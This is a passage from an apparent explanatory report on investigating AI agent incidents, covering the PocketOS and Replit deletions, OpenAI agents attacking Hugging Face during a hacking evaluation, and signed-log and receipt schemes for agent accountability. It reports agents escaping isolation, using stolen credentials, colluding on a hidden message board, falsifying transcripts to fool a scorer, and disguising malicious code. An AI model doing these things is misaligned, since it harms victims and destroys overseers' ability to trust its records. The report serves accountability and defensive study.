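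| PocketOS | A readable file held a token for the whole account, and API deletions took effect at once | Search files for tokens, list what each allows, and delete a test volume through the API | Railway delayed API deletions by 48 hours |
| AWS | An engineer's role allowed more than expected, and changes needed no second approval | Compare the role with the engineer's duties, and attempt a test change alone | Amazon required peer review for production access |

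A conventional access review could have missed the problem with the PocketOS token. A reviewer who asked about its purpose would have been told that it managed domains, and might have approved it. To find the problem, the reviewer would have needed to check what Railway let the token's holder do. The reviewer would also have needed to search every file the agent could read, since the agent was not supposed to use this token at all. Both the customer and the provider have confirmed this case, unlike the test described on ISACA's blog.

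A restore test, in which staff recover a copy of the data from backup and check that it is complete and recent, would have been just as useful. SaaStr would have already known that rollback worked, without needing to ask the agent. PocketOS would have learned that the newest backup it could restore by itself was three months old, which would have prompted someone to ask Railway what other copies existed and how to reach them in an emergency.

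Replit released its separate development and production databases in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters* adds that the company was developing staging environments. Replit also introduced Plan Mode, which lets users discuss work with the agent without changing the code. Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures because it protects production data even if the model ignores an instruction, as long as the agent's development access does not reach the production database.

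Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used an older API route that bypassed the delay. The company now applies the delay to that route too, and also delays deleting backups. A mistake can be reversed only if someone notices it within two days. PocketOS noticed almost immediately because its customers could not work, but the loss of a rarely used archive might go unnoticed for longer.

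Some of Railway's other measures would not have helped. Its Guardrails feature lets administrators forbid certain actions, but the two policies available at the time covered public domains and network connections, not deletion. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own server for connecting AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of actions. He says this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse one of those actions. The server also would not stop an agent that finds an old token and calls the API directly, as this one did. Railway promised only to reconsider how it presents the choice of access for tokens.

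Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Three months later, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) reported another deletion, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one. That agent also admitted fault, but the backups restored only part of the data.

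## Investigating the 2026 breaches by OpenAI's agents

PocketOS's founder could trace the deletion of his data to one agent through a session log on his own machine. OpenAI faced a much harder investigation in July 2026, after about 700 of its agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, neither company had established that OpenAI's agents were involved.

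The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but this failed. Many of the agents involved had tasks with no valid solution, and they looked for another way to pass.

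OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), with help from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

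### How the companies traced the attack

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have compromised an internal system | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Agents get into production systems; the company cuts them off on 13 July |
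| 16 July | | The company discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents acting against OpenAI's own systems | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and ask for their replacement | The company replies that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its agents' role | |

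The alert of 19 July concerned activity that OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without the alert, though, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find its connection to the attack. Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) is that OpenAI learned of its role by requesting the replacement of credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

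Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server and an account on an outside service where the agents stored files. OpenAI independently found the same account. Neither company had written the other's records, so their agreement is strong evidence linking the agents to the breach. The credentials alone did not prove the link, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too.

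In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board, and the staff who investigated the June alert also found one. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance when they dealt with the compromise in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

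Auditors can learn more from the June alert than from the other failure. The tool worked, and staff read the alert and identified its source correctly. An auditor who tested only whether OpenAI reviewed its alerts might have passed this control. A better test would have been to check who could let a run continue after such a finding, and on what grounds. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

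OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a different one. OpenAI does not report a false alarm rate.

### The records and who held them

| Record | Holder | Who examined it | Could the agents have altered it? |
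|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts, including reasoning | OpenAI | OpenAI and METR | Yes, in part: some contain false results |
| Message board | OpenAI | OpenAI and METR | Possibly: agents had administrator access before OpenAI copied it |
| Security logs | OpenAI | OpenAI and its advisers | Unclear: agents obtained some of the monitoring tool's credentials on 19 July |
| Server logs | Hugging Face | Hugging Face and its advisers | Unclear: agents gained administrator access to parts of its systems |

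Only Hugging Face's server logs were outside OpenAI's control. Hugging Face's forensic team used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions by the attackers. Outside forensic specialists supported that work, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI (2026) says that the security company CrowdStrike helped it check its account of what the agents did on its own and Hugging Face's networks. METR could not draw data directly from OpenAI's systems, and relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for technical details of the attack.

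METR tested whether OpenAI had given it enough transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues drew messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the first set covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then searched for every agent that had used the board and supplied a second set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first.

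A new sample of 100 messages gave a much better result. The investigators found the exact action behind 93 and a likely writer for another six, leaving one unexplained. With one miss in 100, an auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that agents outside the set wrote less than about 5 percent of the messages. If METR had skipped this completeness test, the published account would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

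The test still depended on two records from the same company. OpenAI chose the second by searching for use of the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would appear in neither. Comparing the transcripts with the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's records could reveal such an agent, but neither report gives results from this comparison. Hugging Face's records might also settle a smaller discrepancy about the credentials discovered on 10 July. OpenAI counts 14 working Hugging Face credentials, while Wijk and colleagues count two.

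### False entries in the transcripts

Many agents wrote that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not set up that check, but the agents' belief gave them a reason to falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues found false tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. These transcripts show a different command from the one that ran, or a result that the agent made up. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

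OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's findings partly support this, since it found no case in which an agent changed an entry after the system had written it. But METR's transcripts contain false results, and METR describes these transcripts as the real record, not the local copies that agents could edit. Unless OpenAI means only changes to existing entries, or a different set of logs, METR's specific examples are more convincing than OpenAI's general statement.

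Hashes would not have exposed these results because they were already false when the system recorded them. The false entries that METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the steps that set them up were visible earlier in the transcripts. More careful falsification would be harder to spot, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed some.

### Reading the transcripts with a model that took part

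Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes), far more than three people could read in six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise the transcripts. OpenAI supplied access to its models worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked selected passages themselves.

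Wijk and colleagues report that one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

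GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators were reading the evidence with one of the models they were investigating. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Even an honest analysis agent may share the blind spots of an agent that runs on the same model.

Without the model, investigators could have read only a tiny part of the material in the time they had. A better compromise would be to measure the model's errors. Investigators could insert known events into copies of some transcripts and count how many the model reports, then have people or another company's model read a random sample in full. METR did a similar check on its reconstructed timestamps, comparing 20 of them with exact times from OpenAI, and found errors of a few minutes at most. It has no comparable error rate for its findings about what the agents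 intended.

### The terms of METR's investigation

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with METR. The agreement excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended and how well OpenAI investigated it. OpenAI had also deactivated the research model after the incident, which was a sensible precaution, so METR could not repeat the test with solvable tasks to see whether agents would still attack.

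OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so many of the other quotations are paraphrased. METR accepted no fee. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

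A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for access and editorial independence like those of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR has set out a wider inquiry, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

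The criticism of OpenAI's editorial control is fair, but OpenAI supplied more transcripts when METR's test exposed the gap, which greatly improved the evidence. METR's report is good independent evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It provides almost no evidence on whether OpenAI responded properly, because METR had agreed not to examine that.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

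METR's transcripts included the reasoning these models write out before they act, whereas the PocketOS agent wrote its confession afterward. One agent wrote that exploiting external infrastructure was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An auditor could reasonably cite this as evidence that the limit was in the agent's input and output before the agent broke it.

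The agents' motive is harder to establish. OpenAI says that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The two explanations overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89. When it had to pick a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or runs for about 30 percent. METR did not check these labels closely and considers the two motives hard to separate. There is good evidence, though, that the agents were trying to get a passing score.

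Some evidence for that conclusion is independent of the reasoning text. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This figure does not isolate the effect of an impossible task, because agents with unsolved tasks may also have worked longer and had more time to find the board, but it does show that the agents' complaint matched their situation.

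The victim can draw a similar inference from how the agent behaved. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He described it as exploring what it could do, with some caution.

The reasoning may still leave out what drove the action. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that, in some tasks, the model had earned rewards by exploiting parts of its environment that were supposed to be off limits. This behaviour became more common during one training run. An agent with that history might write that it is joining an attack because its peers are doing so. It could be right about the immediate reason but omit the training that made it likely to join, because a model ordinarily has no record of its training to consult.

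A model could also write reasoning to mislead a reader. METR searched for agents manipulating their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, even among agents that falsified their tool calls. This makes the reasoning more believable in this case, but it may become less so if a model learns that someone reads it. METR notes that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning text. If a company punished a model in training for writing incriminating sentences, the model might stop writing them but continue the behaviour.

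Investigators should not infer that an agent was honest because its reasoning states no plan to deceive. METR's searches found only rare and weak signs that agents meant to evade people rather than automated checks. But the agent that gave its malicious code a harmless description was deceiving anyone who read that description, whatever its reasoning said. Investigators should therefore check such actions directly.

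In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. Investigators of a similar incident involving that model might therefore have to rely less on its reasoning and more on records of its actions.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

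OpenAI took longer to discover and report the Medicare access than it did in the Hugging Face case. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack nine days after the attack began, and informed Hugging Face the day it found the connection. It took at least 44 days to learn of the Medicare access and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out.

Hugging Face's public disclosure may explain part of the difference, since it gave OpenAI a known incident to compare with its own findings. The disclosure does not explain why OpenAI took longer to notify the government once it knew.

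OpenAI's report of 26 August does not mention the Medicare portal, and METR's investigation period began eight days after the portal was accessed. A reader of both reports would have had no reason to suspect the access. To check whether an operator had informed everyone affected, an auditor would need a list of every outside system its agents had reached, with the date the operator notified each owner. The list of systems would have to come from network records, because a report on one incident does not cover them all.

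### How office agents differ

The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked under very different conditions from an accounts payable agent. OpenAI had disabled safeguards, given the agents hacking tasks and let some of them work for days. It had also trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could reduce agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. This is the company's own measurement, but it is a good reason not to assume that office agents would attack at the same rate.

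An office agent can do harm more easily in another respect, because its operator has already given it valid credentials for business systems, which it can misuse without having to escape from anything. The PocketOS agent, for example, had no hacking task.

An ordinary company would also find such a breach harder to investigate than OpenAI did. OpenAI had its models' full reasoning, a security team and outside experts. A company that buys access to a model may receive only a summary of the reasoning, or none. Few companies could spend $300 analysing each transcript. The system that an office agent misuses is likely to belong to the same company, so no outside victim would raise the alarm or keep a second set of records.

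## Signed logs and receipts, and what a signature proves

A company that has no outside record of its agent's actions can still make its own log harder to falsify. Cryptographers developed the main techniques for ordinary computer logs in the 1990s and 2000s, and several projects now apply them to agents. How much they help an auditor depends on who holds the keys and whether a copy or hash of the log is kept outside the operator's control.

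### Hash chains and checkpoints

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry covers both the entry's text and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, H is a public hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. For example, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the word "GENESIS" for h₀.

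Suppose the accounts payable agent's log has three entries, and someone later changes the account number in the second. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read letter from supplier 114 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Changed supplier 114's account to one ending in 8830 | a940 | e318 |
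| 3 | Closed the task | 5b2d | 09f6 |

If the editor doesn't change the stored hashes, a checker who recomputes the second one gets e318 instead of the a940 in the log, and knows that something has changed. If the editor replaces that hash too, the mismatch moves to the third entry, whose hash depends on the second hash.

However, computing H requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can also replace the third hash with 09f6, after which the chain verifies again. The defence is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash kept by someone the log's holder cannot influence. If the external auditor received 5b2d on the evening of the original run, a log that now produces 09f6 at the same entry must have changed. A checkpoint protects only the entries before it, so an operator who sends one each evening can still rewrite that day's entries before sending it.

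Removing entries from the end is even easier, because a shortened chain is still valid. To confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, an auditor needs a checkpoint to compare the chain with. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can confirm this by replaying the chain, but replaying it without a checkpoint is not enough. They do suggest external timestamping to strengthen the storage.

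### Entries from before a break-in

In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a related property, which they called forward integrity. If a log has forward integrity, an intruder who takes over the logging machine cannot change earlier entries undetected. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) gave a method that needs little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading those entries.

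The method changes the key with every entry. The machine starts with a secret key, K₀, and a trusted party keeps a copy. For each entry, the machine computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that depends on the entry and the current key. It then derives the next key with a one-way function, in simplified form Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ), and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in when the machine holds K₅₀₀ can forge every later entry but cannot work backwards to K₄₉₉ to produce a valid MAC for an altered earlier entry. The trusted party can recompute all the keys from K₀ and check the log.

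Forward integrity would help if an agent gained control of its monitoring partway through a run. OpenAI's agents obtained some of a monitoring tool's credentials on 19 July 2026. With forward integrity, an investigator could still trust that the tool's earlier log entries were unchanged. But an operator who keeps the initial key, K₀, could forge the entire log.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a chain against a checkpoint, an auditor has to recompute every hash between them. A Merkle tree needs far fewer steps. The logging software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For four entries:

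root = H( H(H(e₁) ‖ H(e₂)) ‖ H(H(e₃) ‖ H(e₄)) )

To prove that e₂ is in the log, the holder gives the auditor e₂, the hash of e₁ and the combined hash of e₃ and e₄. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the copy they received earlier. This inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A log of a million entries has 20 levels, so the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The auditor can check one supplier's record without seeing any other supplier's data.

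*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a tree-based log designed for cases in which the log's keeper may be dishonest. The keeper must prove to auditors that individual entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with the versions they saw before. In benchmarks, the implementation handled more than 1,750 new events or 8,000 audits a second. Crosby and Wallach stress that the scheme depends on auditors demanding these proofs.

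Auditors also need to compare roots with each other, because a dishonest keeper could maintain two internally consistent versions of a log and show one to the external auditor and the other to a customer. Publishing each root where everyone sees the same value exposes the discrepancy.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a chain, Merkle trees and public checkpoints. The prototype intercepts an agent's tool calls and records, for each action, what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, whether a person approved, what was executed, what changed, which sources the agent had consulted, which software version was running, and who delegated the task. It omits the model's reasoning, partly because providers may prohibit logging it.

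After every 100 entries, the recorder builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ and links it to the previous batch by computing Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁). It then publishes the 32-byte result on a public blockchain. The threat model is an attacker who takes over the agent's machine at some point and tries to rewrite the logged history. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried each of four attacks at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries.

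| Attack | Detected with the chain only | With Merkle trees added | With public checkpoints added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap two entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed one edit and one deletion, both at the end of the log, where no later entry held a hash that could reveal them. The 90 percent detection rate therefore reflects the choice of ten test positions, not how often a chain fails in general. The first three attacks left the remaining hashes unchanged, but an attacker who controls the whole log could rebuild both the chain and the trees, so only the public checkpoints protect against an operator who wants to rewrite the log.

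The overhead is low. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation on a test network but assumed the fees.

If an agent takes one action a second, batches of 100 entries leave up to the last 100 seconds unprotected. The accounts payable agent takes 2,200 actions a day, so it would need about 65 minutes to fill a batch. Its operator could rewrite those entries until the checkpoint, so it would make sense to publish checkpoints at fixed times too. Publishing checkpoints for its 200,000 actions a quarter would cost about $4.60 on the cheaper network.

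In the dispute over Kiro, an approval field like this one could have shown whether the agent asked the engineer before it deleted the environment. A public checkpoint from that day would have shown whether Amazon rewrote the entry later. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver sign the specific action, because unsigned text in the field doesn't prove that the approver agreed to it.

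The recorder is not designed to guarantee that it captures every action. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest making it harder to bypass by running the tool gateway on trusted hardware that can prove which program it is running, but they have not built this. They tested the recorder mostly on synthetic activity, with 38 events from real coding agents to check the overhead, and they report no deployment.

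### Recording the decisions around an agent

Ojewale and colleagues describe an architecture that records more than individual actions. Small pieces of software called emitters capture events from training, deployment and monitoring. A store keeps these events in an append-only log, which auditors can search and verify with a set of tools. People add their own decisions to the same log, including approvals, statements of compliance and waivers of normal controls, each with a named owner and a reason.

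This suits the change-control tests described earlier, because an auditor could see in one sequence whether the accounts payable agent's new prompt went live before or after someone approved it. A model provider could also use the architecture to publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log without revealing the contents. If the vendor agreed to do this, customers could have evidence of its updates, which they often lack now.

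The approvals are less secure than the chain around them because signing them is optional. An unsigned approval shows only that someone with access to the log typed a manager's name. Ojewale and colleagues have published a small proof of concept and describe its overhead as modest, but give no measurements.

### Who holds the signing key

An auditor who relies on a digital signature has to know who controls the key. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares several projects on this point. In the Agent Passport System, the agent signs a receipt for its own action. In NabaOS, described in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the harness signs the receipt. In AgentROA, another draft submitted to the IETF, a gateway run by the operator holds the key. In Sello, Figuera's own protocol, the service that receives the agent's call holds it.

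| Signer | Example | What the signature guards against | What it does not guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Agent Passport System | Outsiders forging statements in the agent's name | The agent signing a false statement |
| The harness | NabaOS | The model inventing or misreporting tool results | A compromised harness or a dishonest operator |
| The operator's gateway | AgentROA | The agent or harness misreporting calls that pass through the gateway | A dishonest operator, or calls that avoid the gateway |
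| The receiving service | Sello | The agent and its operator forging a service's receipt | A colluding service, or actions that reach no participating service |

If an agent holds its own signing key, an injected instruction could get it to reveal or misuse the key. Anthropic's older token design had the same weakness. According to Figuera, another project, Pipelock, treats signing inside the agent's process as the weakest arrangement. Pipelock currently signs at a component the operator deploys, and lists an independent witness as a future feature.

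### Tool Receipts

Basu's NabaOS is designed to catch models that misreport what their tools returned. The harness runs each tool call and writes a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and a few extracted facts such as an email's sender. The harness also adds an HMAC, a MAC built from a hash function, using a key kept from the model. The model writes its answer and tags each claim with the receipt that supports it. If the answer lists five emails but the receipt records three, the checking software flags the claim.

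Basu tested this on 1,200 scenarios with planted errors and 600 without, in four languages. He reports that NabaOS caught 91 percent of the errors, raised false alarms in 4 percent of the clean scenarios and added 12 milliseconds per response. Detection rates for the six types of planted error ranged from 78.4 percent for invented web sources to 94.2 percent for invented tool calls. The six types were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their rates, which is about 87 percent, not 91. Basu does not explain the discrepancy, or why the software missed almost 6 percent of the invented calls when it only had to look up whether a receipt existed.

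The published formula for the HMAC also leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the number would invalidate the receipt. Someone could therefore alter either field undetected unless the checker recomputed it from the original output.

An HMAC is also less useful to an outside auditor than a digital signature, because the same key creates and verifies it. An auditor who can check the receipts can also forge them, and so can the harness. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), a separate service beside the harness signs each receipt with a private key, so an auditor can check receipts without being able to forge them, though the operator still runs that service. The paper's results are difficult to rely on, because the cut in detection time compared with simpler log monitoring is 12.4 percent in the text but 45 percent by the table's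 figures (from 21.8 to 11.9 seconds).

Both works are single-author preprints that report no deployment. Basu's approach could still help a user in Lemkin's position, because if Replit's agent reported results from a test it had never run, that test would have no receipt.

### Sello, step by step

Sello is designed for owners who don't trust the agent or the company that hosts it. It works as follows.

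1. The owner creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The agent's authorization token carries the public one, and the token's issuer signs the token.
2. The agent presents the token when it calls a service. The service checks the issuer's signature and then performs or refuses the action.
3. The service writes a receipt that contains the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
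4. The service encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, signs the encrypted package with its own key and submits it to a public Merkle log. Independent witnesses countersign the log's roots.
5. The owner searches the log for the hash of the token, checks each package's inclusion proof and signature, and decrypts the receipts.

The signed token prevents the agent from substituting another encryption key, which would make the receipts unreadable to the owner. Sello also guards against anyone who steals a service's signing key and backdates forged receipts. To decide whether a receipt came before the key was cancelled, the owner uses the time the log accepted the receipt, not the time written in it.

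A receipt for a change of supplier details is outside the operator's control if a bank hosts the payment system, but it is much less useful to an external auditor if the company runs the system itself. In both cases the receipt contains only a hash of the request, so an auditor needs a copy of the original request to see which account number the agent entered.

The encryption is also a problem for an external auditor, because the owner could choose which receipts to reveal. However, every package visibly carries the hash of the token, so an auditor who knew the hash could count the packages and ask the owner to decrypt them all. Figuera suggests encrypting receipts so that a regulator can read them too, but has not built this.

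On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. A signed package was 467 bytes, so the accounts payable agent's 200,000 actions a quarter would take up about 93 megabytes. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so the times exclude the delay of sending receipts to a public log.

Figuera acknowledges that Sello has limits. If an agent acts without calling a participating service, there is no receipt, and the owner can't tell this from the agent having done nothing. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt. The log could also return only ten of an owner's twenty receipts, all of them valid, without revealing that the others exist. To address such omissions, Figuera suggests downloading the entire log, using several logs, or having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete. The current version of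 Sello guarantees none of these.

Stolen credentials would cause another gap. When OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face credentials, any receipt would have gone to the credentials' owner, not to OpenAI. That would have helped the victim notice the attack, but OpenAI would have found nothing by searching for its own agents' tokens.

The largest obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Services would bear the cost of issuing receipts, but the agents' owners would get most of the benefit. He thinks services might start issuing them if laws required receipts, payments depended on them, or customers paid more for services that provided them. Sello is still a draft by a single author, with working code.

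### Agent non-repudiation

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) defines non-repudiation, the subject of NIST's AU-10 control, for agents. For every action in a chosen class, such as tool calls or file writes, the log must contain an entry that establishes which agent acted, what went in and came out, and where the action falls in the session's order. Nobody, including the agent and its operator, can later deny or alter any of this without a verifier finding the altered entry.

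In the K-Veritas software, an outside server signs a starting record that names the class of actions. Each later entry joins a hash chain, and the server signs the final hash when the session closes. The server sees only hashes. The operator could still rebuild the chain between the two signatures. Some of OpenAI's agents worked for days, and in a session that long the server would also need to sign regular checkpoints.

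Keita and Homan also require completeness "by construction", meaning that no action in the class can take effect until its entry is in the log. Telling the agent to log its own actions does not qualify. The requirement is sound but hard to combine with the rule that the entry must contain the output. A payment system returns its confirmation only after it has changed the bank details, so a log would need one entry before the call and another after it. If the harness crashed in between, an auditor would know that the agent had attempted the change but not whether it had succeeded.

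K-Veritas has a recording hook where the agent calls its tools, which is meant to make the log complete. Keita and Homan say this leaves no action in the class unlogged, but that is true only if the agent has no other way to act. An agent that can run its own code might open a network connection that the hook doesn't record. Keita and Homan acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that someone who controls the operating system can defeat software of this kind, and an operator usually has that control. The paper is mainly about scientific experiments and gives no measurements of agent sessions.

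### Reading a valid signature

Suppose an auditor receives a receipt for a change of bank details, with a valid signature from the bank that hosts the payment system. The signature is strong evidence that someone with the bank's key signed those contents and that nobody has edited them since. It is weaker evidence of who requested the change, because the receipt identifies the caller by its token and would look the same if a clerk or another agent had used that token. Railway's record of the deletion at PocketOS had this limitation.

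The receipt could also accurately record a fraudulent change. The bank knows that it replaced one account number with another, but not whether the new account belongs to the supplier. When the harness signs, even the description of the action may be false, and a hash chain built over false entries still verifies. Dai and colleagues tested this in an experiment. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) therefore reports the structural integrity of its records separately from whether the evidence supports the claims made. An auditor's report could do the same, so that readers don't take verified signatures as proof that the entries are true.

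Nor can any number of valid signatures establish completeness, since, as Zhao points out, an omitted violation can leave the agent log unchanged.

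## An experiment on whether anyone can check an agent's log

When only the harness has written a run's log, an auditor who did not observe the run has nothing to compare the log with. In the preprint *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues tested three ways of checking such a log: a seal computed by the harness, a careful reading by a model or a person, and a comparison with a second account that the harness did not write.

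### Logs that only the harness writes

Dai and colleagues first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote the log itself and, in one case, also computed its checksum. The other thirteen kept nothing comparable.

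A language model did the scoring and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the last. People rechecked other parts of the audit, but not this part. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code, so its findings don't cover their logs.

Dai and colleagues sealed the log of aider, a coding harness, with a hash chain and then made aider log falsely. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a one-sentence claim that every test had passed. The hash chain still verified on all 28 logs.

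SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, left gaps in its logs even when no one had tampered with them. It accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or includes a disallowed argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but it logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked at least one call. In total, 37 of the 412 calls the model sent were missing, two of them for reasons that Dai and colleagues could not explain.

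SWE-agent doesn't carry out the calls it rejects, so these gaps mostly hide attempts rather than changes. Attempts can still matter to an auditor. For example, if a supplier's letter led the accounts payable agent to request changes to three suppliers at once, and the harness rejected the request because of its format, that request might be the earliest sign of a prompt injection.

Of 365 unaltered logs, 33 would have misled a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent and two from aider. These logs looked as orderly as the others, and Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because they had a separate record.

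### What readers noticed

In the main experiment, five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) worked on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes. Dai and colleagues repeated the runs with models from two other vendors.

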